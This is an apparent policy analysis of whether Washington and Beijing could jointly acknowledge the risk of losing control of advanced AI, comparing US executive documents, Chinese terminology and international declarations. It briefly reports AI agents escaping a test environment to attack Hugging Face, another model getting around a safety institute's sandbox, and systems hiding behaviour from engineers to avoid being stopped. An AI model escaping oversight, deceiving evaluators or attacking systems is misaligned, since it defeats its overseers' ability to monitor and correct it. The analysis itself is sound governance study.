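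Klare reads the two June documents together as a more cautious policy, prompted partly by evidence that advanced models had got around limits set by their developers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, reached the opposite conclusion in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare and the group are looking at different risks. Trump cut back much of what Biden had written on civil liberties, but kept the requirement on control of the machines and defined it more precisely. Klare's explanation of the motive is plausible, though neither document mentions a case in which a model got around its developers' limits.

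### The Accord and Trump's own words

On 29 September, five days after he hosted Xi in Washington, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the one-page accord. Each company agrees to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models" and to make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are each to check that the controls work.

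The clause about unintended hacking describes what happened in July without naming it. Of all the documents Trump has signed, this one comes closest to acknowledging that an AI system might do harm without anyone misusing it. It covers only the milder risks, since the signatories promise to find and fix problems but do not address a system they could not fix. It also makes the companies responsible for this work, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they do not share an official auditor or a testing method.

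Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. As the technology develops, however, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text. Trump had cancelled a signing in May over a voluntary review, but he now endorsed the idea that rules might become necessary. On the same day, Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, a position that had hardly changed since Paris, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

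Trump's remarks vary more than the documents he signs, so the documents are a better guide for Chinese negotiators to his settled opinion. His September post calling the Department of Justice America's guardrail fits the June order, because prosecutors deal with people who misuse AI. In Shenzhen eight weeks later, he again rejected global regulation, then announced joint guardrails with Xi. He also told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we have to watch it" and manage its "bad elements" carefully, according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. He has not said whether "bad elements" means criminals or the AI systems themselves.

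### Would an American acknowledgment last?

A government considering whether to sign a text with the United States will want to know what the next president would do with it. What happened to the earlier documents gives some indication.

| Document | What it recognises | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Loss of control, as "evasion of human control or oversight"; misuse | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
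| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | "System autonomy" and "unintended behavior", but not loss of control by name; misuse | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Neither | In force |
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Misuse by authoritarian governments | No legal force |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Misuse; models that are hard to predict, but not loss of control | Recommendations, with no legal force of their own |
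| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Neither | In force |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Misuse only | In force |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Requires control over military and intelligence AI; does not name its loss | In force |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Misuse; models that hack "in unintended ways" | Voluntary |

Biden's explicit wording on loss of control was in force for less than 15 months. No federal document now in force names it as a danger, unless the unpublished framework does.

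Federal support for interpretability research has continued from Biden to Trump. Biden asked agencies to support it in 2024, the AI Action Plan included it in 2025 and added research on control, and NSPM-11 made controllability a priority in 2026. Both administrations also asked companies to volunteer their frontier models for government testing before release. Career staff and engineers in the agencies probably account for some of this continuity, since they face the same technical problem whoever is president. The military reason for control is also hard to dispute, because commanders want weapons that follow orders.

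Whether the US government calls loss of control a danger, and whether it requires companies to report it, changes with the president. Trump dropped both policies in January 2025. He also refused one version of the May order, then signed a nearly identical one after his view of the politics changed, which shows how personal these decisions can be. A partner should therefore worry that Trump, as well as his successor, might disown an acknowledgment.

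A joint statement would have no legal force in the United States, so a president could abandon it without revoking it, simply by no longer repeating it. Congress could make the acknowledgment more durable by passing a law, which a later president could not repeal alone. But the White House (2026) proposal for a national AI policy framework was still not law in July, and the Accord leaves codification for later.

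An acknowledgment signed by Trump might still outlast one signed by Biden. Democrats in both chambers asked Trump in September to negotiate with China on AI, so a Democratic successor would have little reason to abandon it. A Republican successor would have to contradict Trump to drop it, but could contradict Biden without political consequences. The main doubt on the Republican side is Vance, who would take over if Trump left office early and has been more consistent than Trump in declining to focus on safety.

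The wording would matter too. On 29 September Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and documents other than statutes (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Because the term is associated with him, a successor who wanted to drop it might drop the whole sentence. American drafters could avoid that by describing the systems instead of naming them. They could take the rest from NSPM-11 and write that people might become unable to monitor advanced systems and take corrective action. Trump has already signed most of those words, and his agencies have to build tests around them.

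The administration's next official statement on AI risk should come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due about 1 February 2027. If it lists loss of control among the risks, American negotiators will have a current US government document to cite, which they have lacked since January 2025.

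## Whether the two sides mean the same thing by human control

If the Super Intelligence Force does list loss of control in February, negotiators will still have to check whether the American and Chinese terms mean the same thing. Officials and experts use "human control" to mean at least four different things, and a government can have one without the others.

| Kind of control | What people must be able to do | Chinese use | American use |
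|---|---|---|---|
| Command over force | Decide whether to use a weapon | The Defence Ministry's warnings about algorithms in war | The Pentagon's "human judgment"; Bessent on Shenzhen |
| Operator control | Supervise a system, correct it and stop it | TC260's circuit breakers; rules for AI agents | The definition of "controllable" in NSPM-11 |
| State control | Decide who has the technology, where its parts come from and what it tells the public | 安全可控, "secure and controllable"; standards for chatbots' answers | Export controls, though officials don't call them "human control" |
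| Control over superhuman systems | Correct machines more capable than any person | Yi Zeng and other scientists; a warning in TC260's newest framework | The Center for American Progress and other advocates |

### Command over force

The two governments have come closest to shared wording when addressing the use of force, in the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen. Their armed forces, however, use different terms. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each shot. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences, knowing what they will fire at, has exercised judgment even though nobody approves each interception. At the UN talks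 on autonomous weapons in Geneva, American diplomats have argued against making "human control" the standard, because they think what matters is whether a weapon carries out its commander's intention.

China uses "human control" more readily, but it has defined the weapons it would forbid narrowly. In April 2018 its diplomats in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a paper for the same talks, China defined such weapons by five features: they are lethal, they work without human intervention throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, so the definition rules out very little. Still, a weapon that nobody can stop and that learns beyond what people expected is out of control, so Chinese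 diplomats were already describing that danger in 2018, though only in weapons.

In November, Bessent spoke of keeping "human judgment" in command of AI, which is the Pentagon's term rather than Xi's. He may not have meant anything by the choice, but a Chinese drafter would have reason to ask whether he did.

A person's involvement can also provide very little control. On 19 September CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo. World Weekly (世界周刊), a programme on Chinese state television, retold the story on 5 October and said the system had thought the ship was carrying nuclear material. An officer rechecked the intelligence just before the operation and found that AI had helped to write it. If he had not, a person would still have given the order to board, which would have satisfied a rule that people must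 take part in military decisions.

### Operators, states and machines beyond us

The two governments are close on operator control, since NSPM-11 and TC260's framework both call for people to be able to supervise a system and step in. They differ more over who those people are. The American definition concerns the agencies that use the system. Chinese regulators are also writing rules under which the user of an AI agent keeps the authority to decide, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Such rules protect a customer whose shopping agent tries to spend too much. They would have done little in the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved had no customer and the people who needed to notice the attack worked for OpenAI.

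The Chinese and American vocabularies differ most over state control. According to the China Media Project, the Cyberspace Administration, which sets the standards for what Chinese chatbots may say, sits directly under the Party's propaganda department. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel behind and reassert control when they feel strong. A chatbot can pass every political test and still deceive the engineers who examine it, so an American negotiator cannot infer operator control from successful state control. Washington also controls technology, through export rules and efforts to keep strong models away from non-state actors, but American officials treat that as security policy and would not think of it when they read "human control" in a communiqué.

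The fourth kind of control worries scientists and campaigners most. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed it with a People's Daily commentator in *Superintelligence development* (China Daily, 2026). In the Macau Post Daily reprint, he warns that if a superintelligent system's goals conflict with human values, "even minor deviations could be amplified by its capabilities". According to MIRI, he said on a panel with Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. The Center for American Progress means much the same when it writes of keeping "human control over AI" despite the race.

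Chinese regulators have moved somewhat towards this view. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework warns that the speed and direction of AI's self-improvement might go beyond what people can control, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *既要防失控又不愿落后* (2026). But Li Mingjie of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the newspaper that Chinese policymakers mostly think of AI as a general technology like electricity or the steam engine, and see safety as the brakes that let a driver go faster with confidence. Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that American companies may already sense risks that Chinese developers will notice only when they get closer to the same level.

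Brakes are a good comparison for operator control, but they assume a driver who can see the road and a car that does not resist stopping. A system that could predict its engineers' actions better than they could might hide the behaviour that would make them stop it. Someone who thinks only of brakes can therefore sincerely promise human control without having considered the case that worries Zeng.

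Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, thinks that experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Lin Chin-fu, who directs a technology law institute in Taiwan, similarly told Lianhe Zaobao that different systems use different policy vocabularies for the same uncertainty. Tse and Lin are probably right about the experts. There is less evidence that officials agree, because Chinese leaders have far more often said that AI must stay under human control than said what could go wrong.

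### What 失控, 可控 and 安全可控 cover

The Chinese words 失控 (losing control) and 可控 (controllable) share the character 控, "control", and neither indicates who does the controlling. 安全, the first half of 安全可控, covers both "safety" and "security" in English. When 17 Chinese companies published their pledge on 人工智能安全 in Chinese and English in December 2024, the English version used both words.

可控 ("controllable") can have two different meanings even on a single page. In 2021 Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues published *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence") in a Chinese engineering journal. Their abstract lists the 不可控性, "uncontrollability", of a machine with its own consciousness among the sources of danger. The journal ran the article in a series on 自主可控 AI, "independent and controllable", a phrase that usually means not having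 to rely on foreign suppliers. Treating every use of 可控 in Chinese documents as concern about runaway AI would therefore include a good deal of industrial policy.

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) tried to settle the meaning of 失控 (loss of control) in its talks with Brookings. Each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to the Tsinghua collection of June 2026. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law who shares his name with China's premier, wrote the entry on loss of control in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). He reported that Chinese writing had no established definition of 失控 as applied to AI, and that people define control and then treat anything short of it as loss of control.

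Li Qiang found that the word can mean either that a thing stops working according to its rules or to what people want, or that people lose the ability to manage it. The closest official description he could borrow was a scenario in version 2.0 of TC260's framework, in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent, gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. Chinese regulators had published an earlier form of that scenario in September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

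Under the definition he proposed, an AI system is out of control if it fails to follow the objectives people intended or if "humans are unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation". A misaligned model is therefore out of control even if its developers can quickly retrain it. A Chinese official who used this definition would expect calls about far more incidents than an American official who treated misalignment and loss of control as separate problems.

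Li's entry is broad in other ways. It includes version 2.0's passage on extremists and weapons knowledge, which concerns misuse, and quotes a passage about filters that keep a model's output 可控. Li also suggests borrowing two tests that courts use in international law to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and helps to organise or plan its operations. It has "effective control" over a particular act only if it ordered that act.

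Li proposes putting an AI system in the armed group's place. OpenAI trained and equipped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it set up the exercise they were taking part in, so it had something like overall control. But it did not order the attack, so it lacked effective control. The analogy would help officials decide who is to blame, and it supports Bessent's view that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack. But the analogy doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the agents, which is what the other government would want to know during an emergency.

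In everyday Chinese, 失控 applies to nearly anything that gets out of hand. World Weekly used it for the crisis that boarding the merchant ship might have caused. Li Yan, who heads technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), used it in one sentence for large models and again for military applications. Chinese commentators often use a milder word, 越界 ("overstepping the boundary"), for what OpenAI's agents did, and World Weekly put it in a heading. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), a commentary for the business news service Yicai, Zheng Youde described the July attack as 越界 and argued that isolated cases under test conditions do not prove that AI is comprehensively 失控.

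If the two governments agreed to report cases of loss of control (失控), Li Qiang's definition would easily cover the July attack, but Zheng's might leave it out. Yuyuan Tantian's October article used "serious loss of control" (严重失控), which suggests that its writer also thought 失控 alone was too loose.

### The quarrel over "super intelligence"

The two governments use different terms for the technology. In September the White House said that both had agreed to use "super intelligence", but Beijing replied only that it respected the American wording, and kept 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", in its own list of results. According to World Weekly, when Trump ordered his agencies to adopt the new term, he said that "artificial" means fake, like the media, whereas this technology is real. The programme reported the change as American news and kept calling the talks 中美人工智能对话, the "China–US AI dialogue".

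American officials call the same talks the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and VOA, which the US government funds, has described Hugging Face as an "SI platform". Trump may have mistaken a polite reply for agreement, or Chinese officials may have accepted the term in person but chosen not to publish it. Either way, Beijing's documents differed from the White House's account within a day, which is a reason for caution about Bessent's description of what Xi accepted in Shenzhen.

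Beijing's refusal to adopt the literal translation of Trump's term "super intelligence" may have done less harm than agreement would have. Trump's term covers every kind of AI, including today's chatbots, but in Chinese scholarship the literal translation, 超级智能, refers to something that does not exist yet. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University calls it "a prospective form of advanced AI" in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025). A report he later led has 超级智能 in its Chinese title and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) in its English one, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026). The two sides kept different names but went on talking about the same systems. If Beijing had adopted 超级智能, a Chinese specialist could have concluded that a channel for "super intelligence incidents" had nothing to report.

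The two sides can also use the same phrase and mean different things by it, as they have since May with "constructive strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". In Washington the phrase tends to mean reducing risk between rivals. Wang Yi's explanation tied it to respect for China's "core interests" and to the three joint communiqués on which the relationship is based. Beijing's readout made Taiwan the most important issue, while the White House's fact sheet did not mention it.

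The word "acknowledge" has itself been disputed in one of those communiqués. In 1979 the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used 承认, which can also mean "recognise" or "admit", and the two governments have argued ever since about how much Washington conceded. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 had translated the word as 认识到, "to be aware of". Drafters of a sentence on AI would face the same choice, and 承认 would make an admission that control could fail sound considerably stronger.

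### Liu Chong's shared terms

In late September Liu Chong, who directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at CICIR, proposed that the two countries begin their dialogue by creating a common language for AI risks. The Korean news agency Newspim summarised the proposal on 30 September, citing the South China Morning Post. Liu works on arms control and crisis management and has taken part in unofficial US–China talks on nuclear strategy, according to *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* (2024).

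Liu thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and dangerous systems, so he wants the two countries to adjust their response as the level of risk changes rather than set abstract red lines. They would not need the same industrial policy or share their core technology, but their officials, companies and researchers would need terms that they all understand in the same way. For example, he thinks the terms should settle how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training.

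The last example is surprising because two weeks earlier, China's Foreign Ministry had pushed back against American calls to slow down. Liu was asking only for a shared threshold to be used if risks rise, but any such threshold would effectively be an agreement on pacing. CICIR is linked to the Ministry of State Security, Newspim noted, so people close to the ministry are thinking about dangerous autonomy, even though its minister, Chen Yixin, did not raise it in his September article.

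His plan treats the two countries differently. He wants American companies to disclose risks first, because most of their strongest models are closed to outsiders. But the idea of adjustable levels doesn't depend on that demand, and others have made similar proposals. An article in China-US Focus called for a joint committee of experts and officials to keep an updated list of warning signs, including hazardous autonomy and power-seeking by AI agents. Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute told Lianhe Zaobao that working out together what counts as 失控 would be a more important step than a hotline.

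The two sides may find it difficult to agree on a definition. Dong Ting of Tsinghua wrote in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* (2025) that defining AI risk has become an international competition in which countries and companies promote the definitions that suit them. Terms for behaviour that a tester can observe would be harder to define to suit one side. Zheng reports that TC260's version 3.0 lists several such behaviours, including taking resources without authority, getting round safeguards, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of isolation. Two laboratories could disagree about whether a model was "out of control" and still agree that it had left its test environment.

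### Three candidate sentences

Suppose the two presidents were willing to publish one sentence. Here are three invented ones, from vague to precise.

1. "The two sides agree that AI should always remain under human control."
2. "The two sides recognise the risk of losing control of advanced AI and will work together to prevent it."
3. "The two sides recognise that developers and operators may become unable to monitor, correct or stop an advanced model, even when nobody has misused it, and that this danger may grow as models come to exceed human abilities."

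In the table, "open" means that either government could read that kind of control into the sentence or leave it out.

| Sentence | Command over force | Operator control | State control | Control over superhuman systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "under human control" | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| 2, "risk of losing control" | Open | Yes | Open, in Chinese | Open |
| 3, "unable to monitor, correct or stop" | No | Yes | No | Yes |

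The first sentence is Xi's formula with Trump's name added. An American general could correctly read it as a rule about weapons, and a Chinese regulator could correctly read it as a rule about approved content. It also contains no admission that control could fail. It would be the easiest to sign, and the Chinese government would gain most from it, because Xi has been using the words for months and could claim that Washington had adopted them.

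The second names the danger, and neither side could easily argue that it had nothing to do with operators losing control of a system. But the Chinese text would probably use 失控, whose meaning extends to the armed forces and terrorists' access to weapons knowledge. "Work together to prevent it" also gives Beijing the cooperation clause that American drafters should avoid, given Harding's warning.

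The third avoids most of this by describing the event without the word "control". Two of its verbs come from NSPM-11, and Li Qiang's 有效监督和干预, "effective oversight and intervention", could serve as the Chinese version with little change. "Model" and 模型 mean the same thing, so the drafters could also avoid the dispute over "super intelligence". The "or" is also important. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in July if it had known about them, so a sentence about being unable to monitor, correct *and* stop a model would not cover the attack.

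The final clause would cause the most trouble because it commits both leaders to acknowledging that machines may exceed human abilities, a possibility that Trump has dismissed as a scare and Chinese policymakers rarely discuss. Negotiators would be tempted to cut the clause. The remaining text would still acknowledge the loss of control that operators experience now, but the people who most want a joint statement would feel that the statement had lost its more important half.

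Sentence 3 would also describe China's own industry. The Straits Times reports that in August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the test environment that Britain's AI Security Institute was using to examine it.

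## International texts that both governments have accepted

In November 2023, when Joe Biden was president, the United States and China met with 26 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in England. The governments agreed that "substantial risks" from frontier AI could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". People who say that Washington and Beijing have already acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI are relying mainly on those words. The claim holds for 2023, but none of the main texts on AI that both governments have accepted since then repeats the wording.

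### What they agreed to at Bletchley

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which both accepted, treats misuse and problems of control as separate sources of risk. American officials later did the same in their lists for the 2026 talks.

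"Issues of control" is milder than "loss of control", and could describe a chatbot that ignores an instruction. But the governments went on to say that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Read with the earlier sentence, this most naturally means that a system nobody misused could cause a catastrophe because people failed to control it, though an unintentional catastrophe could also be a laboratory accident caused by a model's bad advice. The governments mentioned control again when they encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control".

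The phrase "alignment with human intent" mostly concerns operator control, since it is hard to read as covering censorship or commanders delegating decisions to weapons. It does not specify whether the intent that counts is the developer's, the user's or the state's. It also does not mention machines that exceed human abilities, and a clause about them would be the most likely to prevent Trump and Xi from agreeing on a new sentence. The governments attributed the risk to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Trump's AI Action Plan starts from the same premise.

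News reports, including the Reuters story by James and Suleiman (2023), *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, said that countries had "signed" the Declaration. The UK government, which hosted the summit, was more careful in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which says the countries attending "agreed to" it. The Declaration itself ends with a list of the countries "represented". New Zealand joined almost a year later.

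The Declaration is a political promise, not a treaty, so a government that ignored it would break no law. In it, governments "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve", and qualify several of their intentions with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate". No parliament ratified it, no body monitors it, and it has no procedure for leaving. It also carries less weight than a statement that two presidents negotiate and issue in their own names, because ministers and officials accepted it on their governments' behalf.

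On the summit's second day, eleven participants, counting the European Union, recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States among them but not China, although China had agreed to the description of the danger that the group planned to test for. It is unclear from the document whether Beijing declined or Britain did not invite it.

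### Human oversight at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, and each of the two governments led one and supported the other's. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the American resolution of 21 March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development. It encourages governments to promote "human oversight" of systems that make or support decisions affecting people, for example by having someone review an automated decision. Such review would help a person wrongly refused a loan, but it depends on the system doing its job and an official being able to overrule it, so it is of little use against an agent that hides what it is doing.

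More than 140 countries co-sponsored the Chinese resolution of 1 July, and the United States supported it. It is about helping developing countries acquire skills, computing power and access to AI, and contains nothing about systems escaping control. Both resolutions exclude military AI. The Assembly adopted them without a vote, and its resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, so neither government had to defend its position in detail or accept an obligation.

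The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future, comes closer. Both governments joined the consensus on it, promising an approach to new technologies with "effective human oversight" throughout a system's life, from early design to retirement. This is wider than reviewing decisions, because it covers development and testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026. But, as with Xi's formula about human control, governments promised to keep oversight without saying that they might lose it.

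### When only one of them signed

The plainest multilateral wording on loss of control comes from a statement that the United States signed but China did not, although China took part in the meeting. In Seoul on 22 May 2024, eight days after strained US–China talks in Geneva, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying or adapting itself without explicit human permission. "Propensity" matters because it extends the concern from what a system could do if asked to what it tends to do.

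China's absence is weak evidence that it rejected the idea. Four months later, TC260 published the early version of its runaway-AI scenario, so Chinese specialists were willing to describe much the same danger in a domestic document. Beijing did not publicly explain its decision. It may have objected to the American allies who dominated the Seoul process, or seen no reason to give Washington a text on runaway AI a week after complaining to it about chip controls.

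The United States had signed the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit and China had not, but their positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025. About 60 signatories, including China, accepted a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement covered access, openness, jobs and energy, but did not mention systems that evade their operators. It did praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety.

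Both governments have stopped endorsing the texts produced at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, both endorsed a call to action under which people stay responsible and accountable for military decisions made with AI. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a "blueprint" that mentions human "control over the use of force", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text affirming human responsibility for weapons that use AI, but neither the United States nor China did. Nine months later, Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on a similar principle. If he was right, the two governments will accept some commitments from each other that they won't accept from a larger group, but the comparison is uncertain because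 there is no written version of what they agreed.

### What both have accepted since 2025

Trump left South Korea before the APEC summit of late 2025, but the United States still took part. APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, announced that it had endorsed the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 there. According to GDN Online, analysts thought the summit's main declaration reflected Washington's views, since it dropped the previous year's references to multilateralism and the World Trade Organization. The AI initiative promises "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems". Its "human-centered approaches" concern workers, education and training, not human supervision of AI.

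Three weeks later the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, so it did not accept the declaration that China and the other members adopted there.

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which followed the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Earlier summits in the series were held at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The series began with a warning about control, but the New Delhi declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI. It includes security and trust as one theme among several and does not mention systems escaping their operators. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but Washington could still endorse the declaration because it committed its endorsers to so little.

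As host of the G20 in 2026, the United States wrote a set of non-binding guidelines, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports an announcement by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the guidelines on 2 September. The guidelines call for a lighter touch in governing AI and other emerging technologies. They advise governments to rely on existing regulators, to weigh "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", and to preserve national sovereignty over technology policy.

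The Principles and the two accompanying documents do not mention loss of control. The G20 ministers' joint statement refers to "secure and trustworthy" AI, and a G20 (2026) list of objectives covers training and jobs. The word "safety" appears once in the three texts, in a passage on how AI could help trading partners compare product tests. The 2026 texts address human control only indirectly, because both the statement and the objectives acknowledge the G20 AI Principles of 2019, which call for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination".

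In one of the Carolina Principles, a passage on faster permits for pilot projects, the ministers recognised that "supervised environments carry lower risk". This is sensible for most of the emerging technologies the passage covers, but the best-documented loss of control of frontier AI took place in a test that people believed they were supervising. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from that test environment less than two months before the principles, and METR reported on the attack the week before them.

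A government that wanted to act on loss of control could still use the Principles, which allow new rules for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". No aviation, medical or banking regulator is responsible for an agent that leaves a company's test environment, so that danger fits the exception quite well. The Principles also call for governments to adapt their rules when "operational evidence" shows that the old ones no longer suit the technology. Nobody at the meeting is known to have proposed using the Principles this way, and the drafters plainly had deregulation in mind.

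### How AI dropped out of the Shenzhen text

China wanted an agreement on AI when it hosted APEC in 2026. In July, a statement from an APEC forum put "the secure development and deployment of AI" first among four priorities (APEC, 2026). At a meeting of senior officials in Dalian in late August, China proposed a separate outcome on "artificial intelligence and the digital economy", according to the APEC announcement. In the week of the leaders' summit, China's proposed statement on AI and human well-being still included tackling the risks of unsafe AI development, the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported.

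APEC's *Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2026), which leaders adopted in Shenzhen on 19 November, is narrower and mostly about jobs and training. It mentions AI only in the name of the 2025 initiative and has no passage on unsafe development. The 2025 initiative referred to "varying levels of digital and AI literacy and foundational AI knowledge", which became "digital and emerging technologies literacy and foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" in the 2026 statement. It looks as if someone replaced the references to AI in a draft.

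The likely cause is the dispute over the term "super intelligence", since Trump ordered its use between APEC's July statement and the November summit. Every member could sign a text that said "digital and emerging technologies". Taiwan's delegation said that disputes over terms, including "AI" and "SI", were holding up the text on the eve of the summit, according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The delegation added that the disputes could not simply be seen as a clash between the United States and China, and that APEC often negotiates until the last moment.

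The danger named in the leaders' main document, the *Shenzhen Outlook* from APEC (2026), is misuse. The document encourages economies to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes". The language versions differ here too. The Russian text quoted in Vesti's *Лидеры АТЭС призвали бороться с мошенничеством и злоупотреблениями ИИ* (2026) refers to the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other new technologies", as does UDN's account of the Chinese version. Beijing could therefore tell its own public that the region's leaders had warned about AI, while the warning in Washington's text did not mention it.

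ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) noted that observers had expected China, as host, to push for AI regulation, but that the leaders only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussion of AI. It called the subject an important point of contention between the United States and China. Nobody has published the drafts, and any of the 21 members could have blocked the wording on unsafe development. Even so, the result suggests that China did not think that wording was worth holding up a summit for. On the same day, China's leader asked Trump to keep AI under human control, in a meeting for which Beijing could write its own readout.

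### Did the wording weaken as the group grew?

The table sets the texts side by side. Quotation marks show exact wording.

| Text | Date | United States | China | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | People stay responsible for military decisions |
| G20 leaders' declaration, New Delhi | September 2023 | Joined | Joined | "appropriate human oversight" |
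| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Joined | Joined | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | "human oversight" |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |
| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building | July 2024 | Supported | Led | None |
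| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | "control over the use of force" |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | "effective human oversight" |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Refused | Signed | None |
| APEC AI Initiative | November 2025 | Joined | Joined | None |
| REAIM document, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Human responsibility for AI weapons |
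| New Delhi AI summit declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |
| Carolina Principles | September 2026 | Led | Endorsed | None |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook | November 2026 | Joined | Hosted | None on control; "deliberate misuse" |

In 2023 and 2024 the wording weakened as more countries took part. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union accepted "issues of control" at Bletchley, while all 193 UN members accepted only "human oversight". One would expect this when every participant can object to a phrase.

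Both governments accepted six of the texts in the table before Trump returned to office, and five of those have some wording on human oversight, responsibility or control. They have accepted four since, and none of those has any. This difference fits the texts' dates better than the size of the groups that agreed to them. The G20 and APEC each have about 20 members, fewer than the Bletchley group, but their texts since 2025 contain no wording on control.

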